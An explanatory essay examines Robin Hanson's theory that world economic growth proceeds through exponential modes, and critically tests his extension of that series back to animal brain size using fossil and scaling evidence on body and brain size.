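# Extending the Sequence of Growth Modes Back to Animal Brains and Early Humans

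## Growth modes and the three human eras

A growth mode is a long period in which some quantity, such as the number of people alive or the output of the world economy, grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in the late 1990s that human history falls into three such modes, hunting, farming and industry, each roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, a fourth and much faster mode could follow, and Hanson has suggested that machines able to do most human work might drive it. Because three modes make a short series, Hanson and others have tried to extend it further back, using data on animal brain size over the last 550 million years and on early human populations over the last two million.

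A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal period of time. A village of 100 people that grows by 1.4% a year has about 200 people after 50 years, 400 after 100 years and 800 after 150. Its doubling time stays at 50 years however large it becomes. A quantity that starts at x₀ and has doubling time T reaches x₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. Doublings are a convenient unit for long histories because ten of them multiply a quantity by about a thousand. The speed-up factor between two growth modes is the earlier mode's doubling time divided by the later mode's.

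### World product and population

World product is the total value of everything people produce in a year. Usable statistics on it go back about two centuries, so for earlier times economists use population instead, relying on an argument associated with Thomas Malthus. If a better plough lets a region grow a tenth more grain, people eat better for a while and more of their children survive. After some generations the region has a tenth more people, each about as poor as before. As long as population catches up in this way, it tracks gains in output whatever their source. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, mentions newly colonised land, capital and technology as sources, and adds that the link has weakened in the last century or so, when wealth grew faster than population.

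Hanson's data come mostly from the economic historian J. Bradford De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) derives output from population, which requires estimates of income per head for periods that left no accounts. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population growth and income per head rose together, and one extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 prices. De Long used this relation to infer earlier incomes from population growth. Inferred income per head rises only from $92 in one million BC to $109 in the year 1 and $195 in 1800. Over the same span, the population series he used, compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, grows from 125,000 people to 900 million, a factor of 7,200.

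Estimates of prehistoric world product are little more than population estimates converted to dollars, so any error in the population estimates carries over. After 1800, world product grew much faster than population because income per person rose too. Population grew sevenfold by 2000, while income per person grew more than thirtyfold in De Long's preferred series. That series includes a factor of four for goods that did not exist in 1800, which De Long admits is somewhat arbitrary. Without it, income per person rose about eightfold.

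Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the older ones, which rested on a single source from 1960, with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people at two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Only these two of the series' 54 data points cover nearly all of the hunting era. Between two million BC and 10,000 BC, the population grew from 10,000 to four million, a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings. Dividing 1.99 million years by 8.6 gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years for the hunting mode.

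### Two ways of joining the modes

Hanson tried two rules for moving from one exponential growth mode to the next. Under the simpler rule, total output is the sum of a hunting term, a farming term, and an industrial term, each with its own starting level and doubling time. The faster terms start too small to make a visible difference, but each eventually outgrows the slower ones. Hanson chose the terms that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product.

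A sum of three terms fitted visibly badly, so Hanson needed a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. It corresponds to no recognised economic era. Hanson says it lets the model move from farming to industry more slowly than a sum otherwise allows, and a rough calculation supports him. In a plain sum, a mode that doubles every 15 years and replaces one that doubles every 860 years would go from 10% of output to 90% in about a century, but the industrial revolution was slower than that.

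His second rule deals with the difficulty directly. It is a CES combination (for "constant elasticity of substitution", a standard form in economics), which joins two terms x and y as

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The power a sets how sharp the transition is. When a = 1, the formula is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, the result is close to the larger of x and y, so growth switches almost instantly from the old rate to the new when the second term overtakes the first. As a approaches zero, the transition lengthens without limit. For three modes, Hanson nests the formula, first combining hunting with farming and then combining the result with industry.

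This is because the growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode, y, is y^a / (x^a + y^a). It is near zero while y is much smaller than x, reaches one half when the two are equal, and then climbs towards one. The larger a is, the more it magnifies any difference between x and y, and the faster the weight shifts.

Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry. The weight on the new mode therefore takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. Hanson still calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one gradual, because he measures each against the pace of the new mode. Farming took over within three of its own doubling times, whereas industry needs nearly seventy. He interprets farming as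 a substitute for hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, and industry as a complement to farming, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques spread to farms.

The table sets out the doubling times from both fits, with the speed-up factors they imply.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Speed-up factor | Doubling time, CES | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
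| Hunting | 230,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 | 909 years | 246 |
| Unnamed extra term | 58 years | 15 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 3.9 (57 from farming) | 6.3 years | 144 |

The two fits agree closely about hunting and farming, but their doubling times for industry differ by more than a factor of two. They describe the same data about equally well, with an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES form, and they have the same number of free parameters. The sum's doubling time of 15 years is close to what economists observed in the twentieth century. The CES form's doubling time of 6.3 years is faster than the world economy has ever grown. The CES curve is still approaching that rate, assuming that the industrial transition is under way and reaches its midpoint only in 2020.

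Hanson checked both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. World product rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum model predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES model predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because the fit to the shortened data put the industrial midpoint at about 2060. The estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson still prefers the CES model.

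World product has since grown more slowly than predicted by the CES curve behind the 6.3-year figure. On that curve, the doubling time in the first two decades of this century should have been about 13 years and falling. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Part of the gap may come from De Long's allowance for new goods, which makes his series grow somewhat faster than ordinary statistics. Even so, the speed-up of 57 from farming to industry is based on observed growth, unlike the speed-up of 144, which relies on an extrapolation.

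The terms of these formulas are easy to take too literally. As Roodman points out, a plain sum implies that the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too low to detect. The farming term equals the hunting term in 4700 BC, but traced backwards it falls below the output of a single person by about 23,000 BC. In the CES formula with a = 0.094, total output at the midpoint of the industrial transition is about 1,600 times either term alone, so the terms cannot be the outputs of two sectors that add up to the economy.

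Hanson's explanation of what causes new growth modes does not depend on the literal reading. He suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming would then have had to wait until there were enough hunters, and industry until there were enough farmers. On this view, most famous inventions, including writing and the steam engine, are part of the ordinary progress within a mode and do not change its growth rate.

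Hanson's model also has a statistical weakness. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never specifies how the errors around his curve should behave. Without that, a small average error cannot show that one model is better than another, since any curve will fit if all the discrepancies are counted as error. The objection has some force here, because Hanson himself observes that the main errors look like unmodelled waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, whereas standard methods assume independent errors.

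### From three modes to a fourth

Hanson infers that if another growth mode is possible, and if it differs from industry about as much as industry differed from farming and farming from hunting, the world economy will one day double in weeks rather than years. He estimates that this mode will arrive within roughly a century, based on the number of doublings each earlier mode went through before the next one overtook it.

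The word "about" matters in that argument because three modes have only two transitions between them, which give only two speed-up factors: 246 and 144 in the CES fit, or 267 and 57 in the sum without its extra term. Two numbers of similar size may reflect a regularity or a coincidence, and the series alone provides no way to tell which. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, and accepts Hanson's extrapolation only as a reasonable best guess. New human data cannot help much, since the next transition is what the argument tries to predict. Hanson turned to the fossil record because an older mode would add a third speed-up factor and a third count of doublings.

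### The versions of the paper

The growth of animal brains was a late addition to the paper's sequence of modes, and its place varies between versions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced the first draft in June 1998, with a current doubling time of 15 years and a next one of between a month and four years. When he circulated a revision in March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the abstract opened with "at least three distinct exponential growth modes", all of them human. Three weeks later, on 12 April, he sent a follow-up message with a new abstract, which said that if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode, each mode grew over a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

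In the 3 May 2000 revision, Hanson put brain size in its own row at the top of both tables, with a doubling time of 34 million years. He took that row from published work on fossils rather than fitting it to the world product data. He put a question mark where a speed-up into the brain mode would go, and warned that brain growth "is not obviously a growth in world product".

A note at the head of the May text points readers to a substantially newer version from October 2000. Hanson's later abstract keeps the sum of four exponentials, the CES combination of three, and the hundredfold speed-up between modes, but it no longer mentions brains and says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. The later conclusion, as Cold Takes quotes it, is also more tentative, saying that the world economy "could see" a very dramatic change within a century, where the May text said it "will likely see" one.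 The doubling time is slightly shorter, however, having gone from "perhaps as short as two weeks" to "roughly two weeks or less".

Hanson kept the brain mode. It is the first biological step in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. He includes it again in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he calls his ability to identify eras before the human ones "very speculative". Sandberg's (2009) *An overview of models of technological singularity* reports the three CES doubling times as Hanson's result and mentions brain evolution only as possible evidence for an earlier mode. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

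## How animal brain size was turned into a growth mode

Hanson derived the brain mode's doubling time of 34 million years from the growth rates of relative brain size and of the mass of the largest living animal. He took both rates from *Exponential Evolution: Implications for Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*, a 1983 paper by Dale Russell, a palaeontologist at the National Museums of Canada. Russell wanted to know how often intelligence evolves on other planets.

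### Russell's question and his data

Russell came to the subject through *Stenonychosaurus*, a small dinosaur that lived in Alberta 75 million years ago. It walked on its hind legs, could close one finger against the others like a thumb, and had larger cerebral hemispheres for its body size than any living reptile. The palaeontologist Darren Naish reports in TetZoo's *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again* that Russell told NASA in a 1979 letter he was spending his evenings on research for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1982 Russell and the model-maker Ron Séguin presented the "dinosauroid", a human-shaped creature that might have descended from such a dinosaur. Naish suspects that Russell already believed evolution tends towards the human form, though he admits this is speculation.

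Russell's first analysis, from the late 1970s, used a formula from Harry Jerison, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles:

brain size = k × (body size)^(2/3).

Larger bodies need larger brains just to run them, and the formula assumes this need grows with the 2/3 power of body size. An animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain four times as heavy to have the same k. The multiplier k therefore measures brain size relative to body size, and Russell treated an animal with twice the k as twice as intelligent.

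He listed the highest known relative brain size at each of fifteen dates, setting the level of worms and insects at 1. He based that first entry on the weights of living animals and dated it to 700 million years ago, when the fossil record of many-celled animals begins. Only four more entries cover the period from then until 75 million years ago: an early jawed fish, a mammal-like reptile, an early mammal and *Stenonychosaurus*. Nine of the other ten are primates, ending with *Homo sapiens* at 354.

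These values did not grow exponentially. Between 35 and 5 million years ago the highest level rose 3.4-fold, or one doubling every 17 million years. Over the next 4.75 million years it rose another 2.6-fold, or one doubling every 3.4 million years. Russell could still draw straight lines through the data because he plotted both age and brain size on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a graph means that relative brain size rises by the same factor each time the age halves, for example from 100 to 50 million years ago and from 50 to 25 million. When Russell extended the later line into the future, it put human brains at three times their present volume in 900,000 years, a doubling time of under 600,000 years.

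Russell also needed two lines, with a break about 230 million years ago. If the older trend had continued, some animal would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. On the younger trend alone, reaching that level from the simplest animals would have taken 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Russell concluded that life is much more likely to arise than higher intelligence.

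The astronomer Frank Drake, a leading figure in SETI, described Russell's work more hopefully. Drake (1981) wrote in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth* that Russell had found that relative brain size grew at a "remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years. Drake inferred that intelligence should appear wherever conditions and time allow. Russell's first analysis supports neither the steady rate nor Drake's optimism, but by 1983 Russell himself had put "exponential" in a title, and this later description is the one that reached Hanson.

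SETI researchers continued to cite the 1983 paper. *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence* (Rospars 2013) cites it while reviewing long-term trends in the size, diversity and brains of living things. Rospars considers the trends real and general and finds no compelling argument that intelligence must be exceedingly rare on planets with life.

### From two rates to 34 million years

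Hanson's two inputs are that the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when animals became common in the fossil record, and that relative brain size has doubled about every 50 million years. By Jerison's formula, brain size is relative brain size multiplied by body size to the power 2/3. When quantities multiply, their doublings add, and raising a quantity to the power 2/3 leaves it with two thirds as many doublings. In doublings per million years, brain size therefore grows at

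1/50 + (2/3)/70 = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295.

At 0.0295 doublings per million years, brain size doubles about every 34 million years. That makes about 16 doublings in 550 million years, eleven from relative brain size and five from larger bodies, which together multiply brain size by about 65,000. The hunting mode doubled every 230,000 years, so the speed-up factor between the two modes is about 150.

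The result depends mostly on Hanson's doubling time of 50 million years, which is shorter than Russell's earlier list would support. A rise from 1 to 354 over 700 million years is 8.5 doublings, or one every 83 million years. With that doubling time instead of Hanson's, brain size would double every 46 million years. If the whole rise took place in the last 550 million years, brain size would double every 40 million years.

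Hanson's figure for body size, a doubling every 70 million years, has some outside support. Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* reports that the mean size of marine animals rose 150-fold in 542 million years, or one doubling every 75 million years, but Hanson needs the maximum size, not the mean. At his rate, the largest animal would have become about 230 times heavier over that period. Counting back from a blue whale of 100 tonnes, the largest Cambrian animal would have weighed more than 400 kilograms, far more than any animal known from Cambrian rocks. If whales belong in the series, the trend misses by a wide margin, even though a fitted trend need not pass exactly through its end points.

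### What a product of two maxima measures

Hanson describes the result as the growth of "maximum animal brain size". Strictly, it is the highest relative brain size multiplied by a power of the largest body size, and the two records usually belong to different species. About 75 million years ago, *Stenonychosaurus* had the highest relative brain size in Russell's list, while the heaviest land animals were long-necked dinosaurs that weighed tens of tonnes and had very small brains. The product is therefore the brain size of a hypothetical animal that combines both records. The series also doesn't follow a line of descent, since the record for relative brain size passes from fish to mammal-like reptiles, to a dinosaur and then to primates.

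Living animals show how large the discrepancy can be. Humans have the highest relative brain size, with about 1.4 kilograms of brain in a body of perhaps 65 kilograms. Blue whales have the largest bodies. A 100-tonne animal with the relative brain size of a human would have a brain of nearly 190 kilograms. The largest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh about 8 kilograms, so multiplying the two maxima overestimates the largest brain size by a factor of about 23, or 4.5 doublings.

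This error does not affect the growth rate if the product was off by the same factor 550 million years ago. If a single Cambrian species held both records, the largest real brain doubled only about 11.7 times, rather than the 16.2 times the formula gives, and its doubling time was 47 million years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on the brains and bodies of the earliest animals.

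The total of 16 doublings is still believable as a rough description of real brains. Sixteen doublings multiply size by about 65,000, and dividing the sperm whale's 8-kilogram brain by that factor gives 0.12 grams, about the weight of a goldfish's brain. That is reasonable for an early backboned animal, though perhaps too large for anything alive 550 million years ago. If the first brain in the series weighed a tenth as much, the doubling time would fall to 28 million years, and if it weighed ten times as much, it would rise to about 43 million.

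Using different species for the two maxima also makes the result sensitive to Jerison's power of 2/3. For a single species, the choice of power doesn't matter, because dividing brain size by a power of body size and then multiplying by the same power gives back the true brain size. Hanson's calculation in effect divides by the body size of a small, brainy animal and multiplies by that of a giant one, so an error in the power no longer cancels. Naish considers Jerison's graphs superseded, partly because they assume that every group of vertebrates fits one of two lines. Even a single line for mammals is doubtful, since Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), as quoted in *Evolution & development of the brain*, found that the relation between brain and body mass in mammals is curved on logarithmic scales, where a fixed power would make it straight.

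A rising maximum is also weak evidence that animals in general were evolving larger brains. Relative brain size might drift up and down at random in every line of descent, without falling below the minimum an animal needs to live. The maximum would then rise as species multiplied and diverged, even if most species stayed close to the minimum. *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich 2011) includes this "diffusion hypothesis" among the possible explanations of how intelligence evolved, and proposes a quantitative test of it. Russell knew of large exceptions to the upward trend. In South America and Australia, which were cut off from other continents for much of the last 60 million years, the relative brain size of native land mammals hardly increased.

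Hanson has a reason to track the largest brains rather than the typical animal's. He suggests that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, and that one such species was enough. This argument fits a series of maxima better than a series of averages, but it calls for a narrower series than the one he used. Sperm whales have brains more than five times as large as ours but no hands, and neither they nor the giant dinosaurs brought an economy any closer.

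### Other estimates of the same trend

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimates in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that computers' information-handling capacity has grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. Computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote. Multiplying these doubling times by ten million gives a doubling time for nervous systems of between 10 and 20 million years, so Moravec's trend is between 1.7 and 3.4 times as fast as Hanson's.

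In an article that gives the same ratio of ten million, Moravec plots the computing power that a thousand dollars would buy each year beside a timeline of when animals with large nervous systems first appeared in the fossil record. To put animals and machines on one scale, he estimated how much computing a program needs to match the human retina, then extrapolated to whole brains by size. The ratio therefore compares the falling price of computation with the growth of nervous systems, rather than measuring brain size.

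A doubling time of 10 million years can only be a round number. At that rate, the largest brain would have doubled 55 times in 550 million years, so the first brain would have weighed less than a bacterium. Even with a doubling time of 20 million years, it would have weighed only about 0.04 milligrams. Brain weights give a slower trend. Going from a goldfish's brain of 0.1 grams to a human's of 1.4 kilograms takes almost 14 doublings. Over the roughly 500 million years since the first backboned animals, that is one doubling about every 36 million years, which is close to Hanson's figure. The two estimates agree partly because both assume a starting brain of about the same size.

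The table sets these rates side by side. The doubling times for Moravec and for Russell's first list are calculated from the figures above.

| What doubles | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest relative brain size, as used by Hanson | 550 million years | 50 million years |
| Highest relative brain size, Russell's first list | 700 million years | 83 million years |
| Average relative brain size of mammals, cited by Russell | last 45 million years | 45 million years |
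| Average relative brain size in the human family, cited by Russell | last 2 million years | 2 million years |
| Capacity of nervous systems, Moravec | human evolutionary history | 10–20 million years |
| Maximum brain size, Hanson | 550 million years | 34 million years |

The mammal average is weak support for Hanson's 50 million years because it comes from one group over less than a tenth of the period. The speed-up factor for the step into the hunting mode depends a good deal on which series is used. Moravec's range would reduce it from about 150 to between 43 and 87, while the slower rate from Russell's first list would raise it to about 200.

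Hanson refers readers to Jerison for the details of brain history, and Jerison's collection records this history more directly than any of these summary rates. It consists largely of endocasts, which are casts of the space inside a skull and show the approximate size and shape of the brain. Jerison, Early and colleagues released digital scans of 172 endocasts, from living and extinct reptiles, birds and mammals, in a paper published after Jerison's death. The casts span 60 million years, about a ninth of the period Hanson's trend covers. At one doubling every 50 million years, the highest relative brain size should have risen about 2.3-fold in that time. In Russell's first list, it rose almost ninefold in the last 35 million years alone, and every record-holder in that period was an ape, an early relative of the apes or a member of the human family.

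## Whether fossils show steady growth in brain size

Hanson's doubling time of 34 million years assumes that the size of the largest animal and the highest relative brain size each grew at a steady rate from the first animals to the first humans. Palaeontologists have since studied both quantities in much larger samples than Russell had. Most of the increase in the size of the largest animals happened in a burst that ended about 450 million years ago. Brains that were large relative to body size evolved late, and only in a few groups.

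### The largest animals

Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, looked for the largest known fossils from each major division of geological time and estimated their volumes from simple shapes such as cones and ellipsoids. The list has only 93 entries, but each gives an upper limit on the size of all collected fossils of the same kind.

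The size of the largest organisms increased by about 16 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) over 3.5 billion years, and roughly three quarters of that increase came in two jumps, each about a millionfold. The earlier jump, around 1.9 billion years ago, coincides with the first visible fossils of organisms whose cells have nuclei. Some researchers think those fossils are tangled strands of microbes, which would move the jump to 1.6 billion years ago at the latest. Maximum size then hardly changed for about a billion years. The later jump, between 600 and 450 million years ago, began with the soft-bodied creatures of the Ediacaran period. Larger arthropods followed in the Cambrian, and still larger shelled relatives of the squid in the Ordovician.

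The maximum size of animals has grown only about 32-fold since the Ordovician, or five doublings in 450 million years, even counting the giant dinosaurs and the blue whale. If a blue whale weighs 100 tonnes, the largest Ordovician animal weighed about three tonnes. Extending Hanson's trend back from the same whale gives a little over one tonne, which is fairly close. The trend does not fit the period before then, when maximum size doubled about every 7.5 million years.

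*Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) compiled the body sizes of 17,208 genera of marine animals from the last 542 million years. It is the source of the 150-fold rise in mean size. Hanson's calculation requires maximum size, which rose more than 100,000-fold, doubling at least once every 33 million years on average. Combined with the growth since the Ordovician that Payne and colleagues found, this means that the size of the largest animal doubled about every 8 million years for the first 90 million years and about every 90 million years after that.

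Hanson's figure and the growth reported in the two studies give these average doubling times:

| What grew | Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest organism of any kind | last 3.5 billion years | 10^16-fold | 66 million years |
| Largest organism, between the jumps | about 1 billion years | almost none | – |
| Largest organism, later jump | 600–450 million years ago | almost a millionfold | 7.5 million years |
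| Largest animal | last 450 million years | about 32-fold | 90 million years |
| Largest marine animal | last 542 million years | over 100,000-fold | under 33 million years |
| Largest animal, as used by Hanson | last 550 million years | about 230-fold | 70 million years |

The choice of period matters less for brain size than it might appear from the table, because Hanson's result depends mostly on relative brain size. His formula gives a doubling time for brain size of 25 million years if the period is 33 million years instead of 70 million, and 36 million years if the period is 90 million.

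The long flat stretches look like upper limits on size. In many well-fossilised groups of animals and plants, the largest species ever to live are within about a factor of 100 of each other in volume, which Payne and colleagues take as a sign of such limits. They suspect that oxygen set some of them, since both jumps came at or soon after a rise in atmospheric oxygen. Many-celled organisms with complex cells had existed for some 600 million years before the later jump, so a more complex body was not enough by itself to cause it. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, a more recent review, likewise treats oxygen as permitting larger and more complex life without directly causing it.

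Anatomy also limited body size. According to *Respiratory medium and circulatory anatomy constrain size evolution in marine macrofauna*, breathing and circulation explain far more of the size variation among living marine animals than feeding habits do.

### Drift away from a small start

The largest body size in a group, like the largest relative brain size, can rise through random drift alone, because species that start near the minimum have far more room to grow than to shrink. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism* calls this passive diffusion and distinguishes it from two other ways body size can increase in a group. Selection may favour larger individuals, or large species may split more often or die out less often than small ones. Passive diffusion raises the average as well as the maximum, as Raia and colleagues (2012) explain, so a rising average does not show which of these processes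 caused the increase.

The shape of the curve is more informative. If the number of species stays constant, passive diffusion raises the logarithm of the maximum in proportion to the square root of time. A maximum that rises 100-fold in the first 50 million years would reach 10,000-fold at 200 million years and a millionfold at 450 million, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. Steady exponential growth requires a steady bias toward larger size. *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents* cites such a bias in the fossil mammals of North America, where John Alroy found that new species were on average 9% larger than their ancestors. At that rate, size doubles about every eight steps from ancestor to new species, for as long as the bias lasts.

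The maximum size of organisms stayed the same for a billion years and then rose a millionfold. Payne and colleagues reject simple diffusion as the whole explanation because it predicts fast growth at the start of life and slower growth ever after. A constant bias toward larger size does not explain the billion years without growth either.

For marine animals alone, there is good evidence of some bias towards larger size. In *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals*, Heim, Knope and colleagues (2014) simulated evolution under three sets of rules. In the first, descendants were equally likely to be larger or smaller than their ancestors, with no limits on size. The second added a minimum size. In the third, descendants were more likely to be larger. The biased simulation best matched the observed changes in minimum, mean and maximum size. Unbiased drift without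 limits should lower the minimum about as far as it raises the maximum, but in the 2015 data the minimum fell less than tenfold. A lower limit on size could explain that, but Heim told Stanford News that unbiased drift did not explain the growth in mean and maximum size well.

One objection is that the sample had to leave out many of the meiofauna, the microscopic animals that live between grains of sand, as *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out. If some of them evolved from larger ancestors, the true minimum fell further than it does in the data, which would make drift more plausible. The omission does not affect the maximum.

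Most of the increase came from classes that were already large early on and later produced more genera than the small ones did, rather than from every lineage growing larger. Nobody knows exactly why, but the team suspects that larger animals benefited from moving faster, burrowing deeper and catching bigger prey.

Trends in body size vary among narrower groups. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* finds no directional trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs (flying reptiles) as exceptions. *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* tracks the largest specimens in four groups of cephalopods, the animals that include squid and octopus. The straight-shelled group that produced the Ordovician giants increased steeply in size at first, then shrank until it died out at the end of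 the Triassic. Nautilus and its relatives grew slowly larger from the Devonian onwards, though their largest species lived in the Jurassic. Ammonites and the group that includes living squid increased in size faster. The maximum size across all animals hides these declines, because when one group shrinks, another includes the largest animal.

### Brains in the fossil record

Brains rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists measure the cavity that held them. This works fairly well for mammals and reptiles, whose brains mostly fill the cavity, but much less well for fish. Fish were the only animals with backbones for roughly the first 180 million years of Hanson's trend.

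Figueroa and Pierce (2026), in *The ray-finned fish blackbox*, compared the brains of living ray-finned fish with the skull cavities around them. The project began when Figueroa could not properly interpret a 300-million-year-old fossil fish brain because biologists had described the brains of so few living species. Harvard University's *A Skull Full of Surprises* (2026) reports that he spent five years scanning fish and found extreme differences in how closely the brain fits its cavity. The skull of a fossil fish therefore often gives little more than an upper limit on brain size. Russell's first list had only one fish for that whole stretch of time.

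Mammals have a much better fossil record, but it does not begin with steady growth. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) scanned skulls from the time after an asteroid killed off all dinosaurs except birds, 66 million years ago. According to SABC News, the sample had 28 specimens from the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the extinction, and 96 from the Eocene, which followed and ended 34 million years ago.

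Bertrand and her colleagues found that after the dinosaurs died, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. She told Science News that she first assumed she had made a mistake (*Mammals' bodies outpaced their brains right after the dinosaurs died*). In the Eocene, several lineages independently evolved larger brains for their size, mainly because the regions that process the senses grew.

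One unusual species can hold the record, so a fall in relative brain size among typical mammals need not lower it. Brains can also grow while relative brain size falls. In Hanson's formula, the growth in body size would make up for part of the decline. Still, his assumption that relative brain size doubled every 50 million years poorly describes the ten million years in which mammals took over from the dinosaurs.

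In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Smaers, Rothman and colleagues used a wider sample of 107 extinct and 1,311 living species. They searched the mammal family tree for branches where the relation between brain and body size changed, then checked each change with a separate statistical test. Many of the early changes cluster around the extinction 66 million years ago, and another cluster falls near 23 million years ago. All five groups with the largest brains (elephants, great apes, the human family, dolphins, and the other toothed whales) may have originated in the last 23 million years, which is the last 4% of Hanson's 550 million years. Parrots and crows also became the largest-brained birds for their size in this period.

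These groups reached high relative brain sizes in different ways. Elephants became much larger, and their brains grew even faster than their bodies. The ancestors of toothed whales seem to have become smaller in both brain and body, with the body shrinking faster, which would mean that relative brain size can reach a record high while the brain itself shrinks. That conclusion about whales depends on how one reads a patchy fossil record.

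In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) tested whether mammals have a general trend towards larger relative brain size, a nineteenth-century idea known as the Marsh–Lartet rule. For 1,504 species, they estimated the total change in relative brain size along the path from the common ancestor to each species. If the species that changed most also tend to have the largest brains, most of the change must have been upwards.

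Mammals as a whole passed this test, but only because of primates, carnivores and rodents. The remaining mammals showed no trend. The trend was by far the strongest in primates, where it lasted more than 55 million years. The branch leading to humans changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. Brain mass increased on over 80% of primate branches and body mass on just under 65%, so the rise in primates wasn't a side effect of smaller bodies.

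This is the best evidence for a driven trend in brain size, but it covers only particular groups and comes from living species, with the past reconstructed by statistics. Payne, discussing body size, warned Stanford News that anyone who works from living animals alone will get the rate of a trend wrong and may get its direction wrong too. For example, the fossils that Bertrand's team scanned show that relative brain size first went down, which few people would have guessed from living mammals.

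As with body size, physical limits may explain why relative brain size did not increase in some groups. Neuroscience News' *Why Warm-Blooded Animals Evolved the Biggest Brains* describes a study which found that body temperature affects brain size in every vertebrate group, because a constantly warm body can supply the energy a large brain needs. Species with larger offspring also tend to evolve larger adult brains. If body temperature does limit brain size in this way, the highest relative brain size could not have risen far until warm-blooded animals evolved, much as the largest bodies could not evolve until there was enough oxygen.

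### The correction for body size

All claims about relative brain size depend on how one corrects for body size. Jerison's formula raises body size to the 2/3 power for every animal. This exponent is the slope of the line relating brain size to body size on logarithmic scales.

Smaers and colleagues divided mammals into 30 groups, each with its own line relating brain size to body size. The slopes range from 0.23 in great apes and in seals and their relatives to 1.10 in the human family. The ancestral mammals had a slope of 0.51. With a slope of 0.23, a species eight times as heavy as another has a brain only 1.6 times as large. Jerison's formula predicts a brain four times as large, so it gives the heavier species a relative brain size 60% lower. Smaers and colleagues attribute the low slope in seals mainly to selection on their bodies, which vary widely in size, so a heavier seal species'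 lower relative brain size is not good evidence that its brain shrank.

They also question inferring intelligence from relative brain size, as Russell did. Polar bears and California sea lions are similar in body size, and the bear's brain is twice as large. Yet relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much brain tissue in regions associated with higher cognition. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, the paper that accompanied Jerison's collection of scans, adds that a cast of the brain cavity rarely if ever preserves changes in how the cortex is organised.

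Venditti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the varying slopes. In their data, one curve fits mammals better than a separate straight line for each order. The curve flattens as body size increases, so groups of larger animals have shallower slopes. They did not compare the curve with the 30 groups that Smaers and colleagues identified, so the two accounts have not been tested directly against each other. Both accounts rule out a fixed power of 2/3.

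The curve seems to hold well beyond mammals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, fitted a single curve to 4,679 species, from insects to whales. Of the 51 smaller groups they checked for exceptions, only five differed clearly from it. A straight line through the same data predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for a sperm whale, while the curve predicts about 7 and the actual figure is 7.8. The bend appears to come from variation within species, because in large species the bigger individuals have only slightly bigger brains than the smaller ones.

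In the mammal data, the slope of log brain mass against log body mass falls by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in body mass, and it is 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. These figures imply a slope of about 0.66 for a two-gram shrew and about 0.37 for a 100-tonne whale, so Jerison's 2/3 power is about right for shrews but too high for larger mammals.

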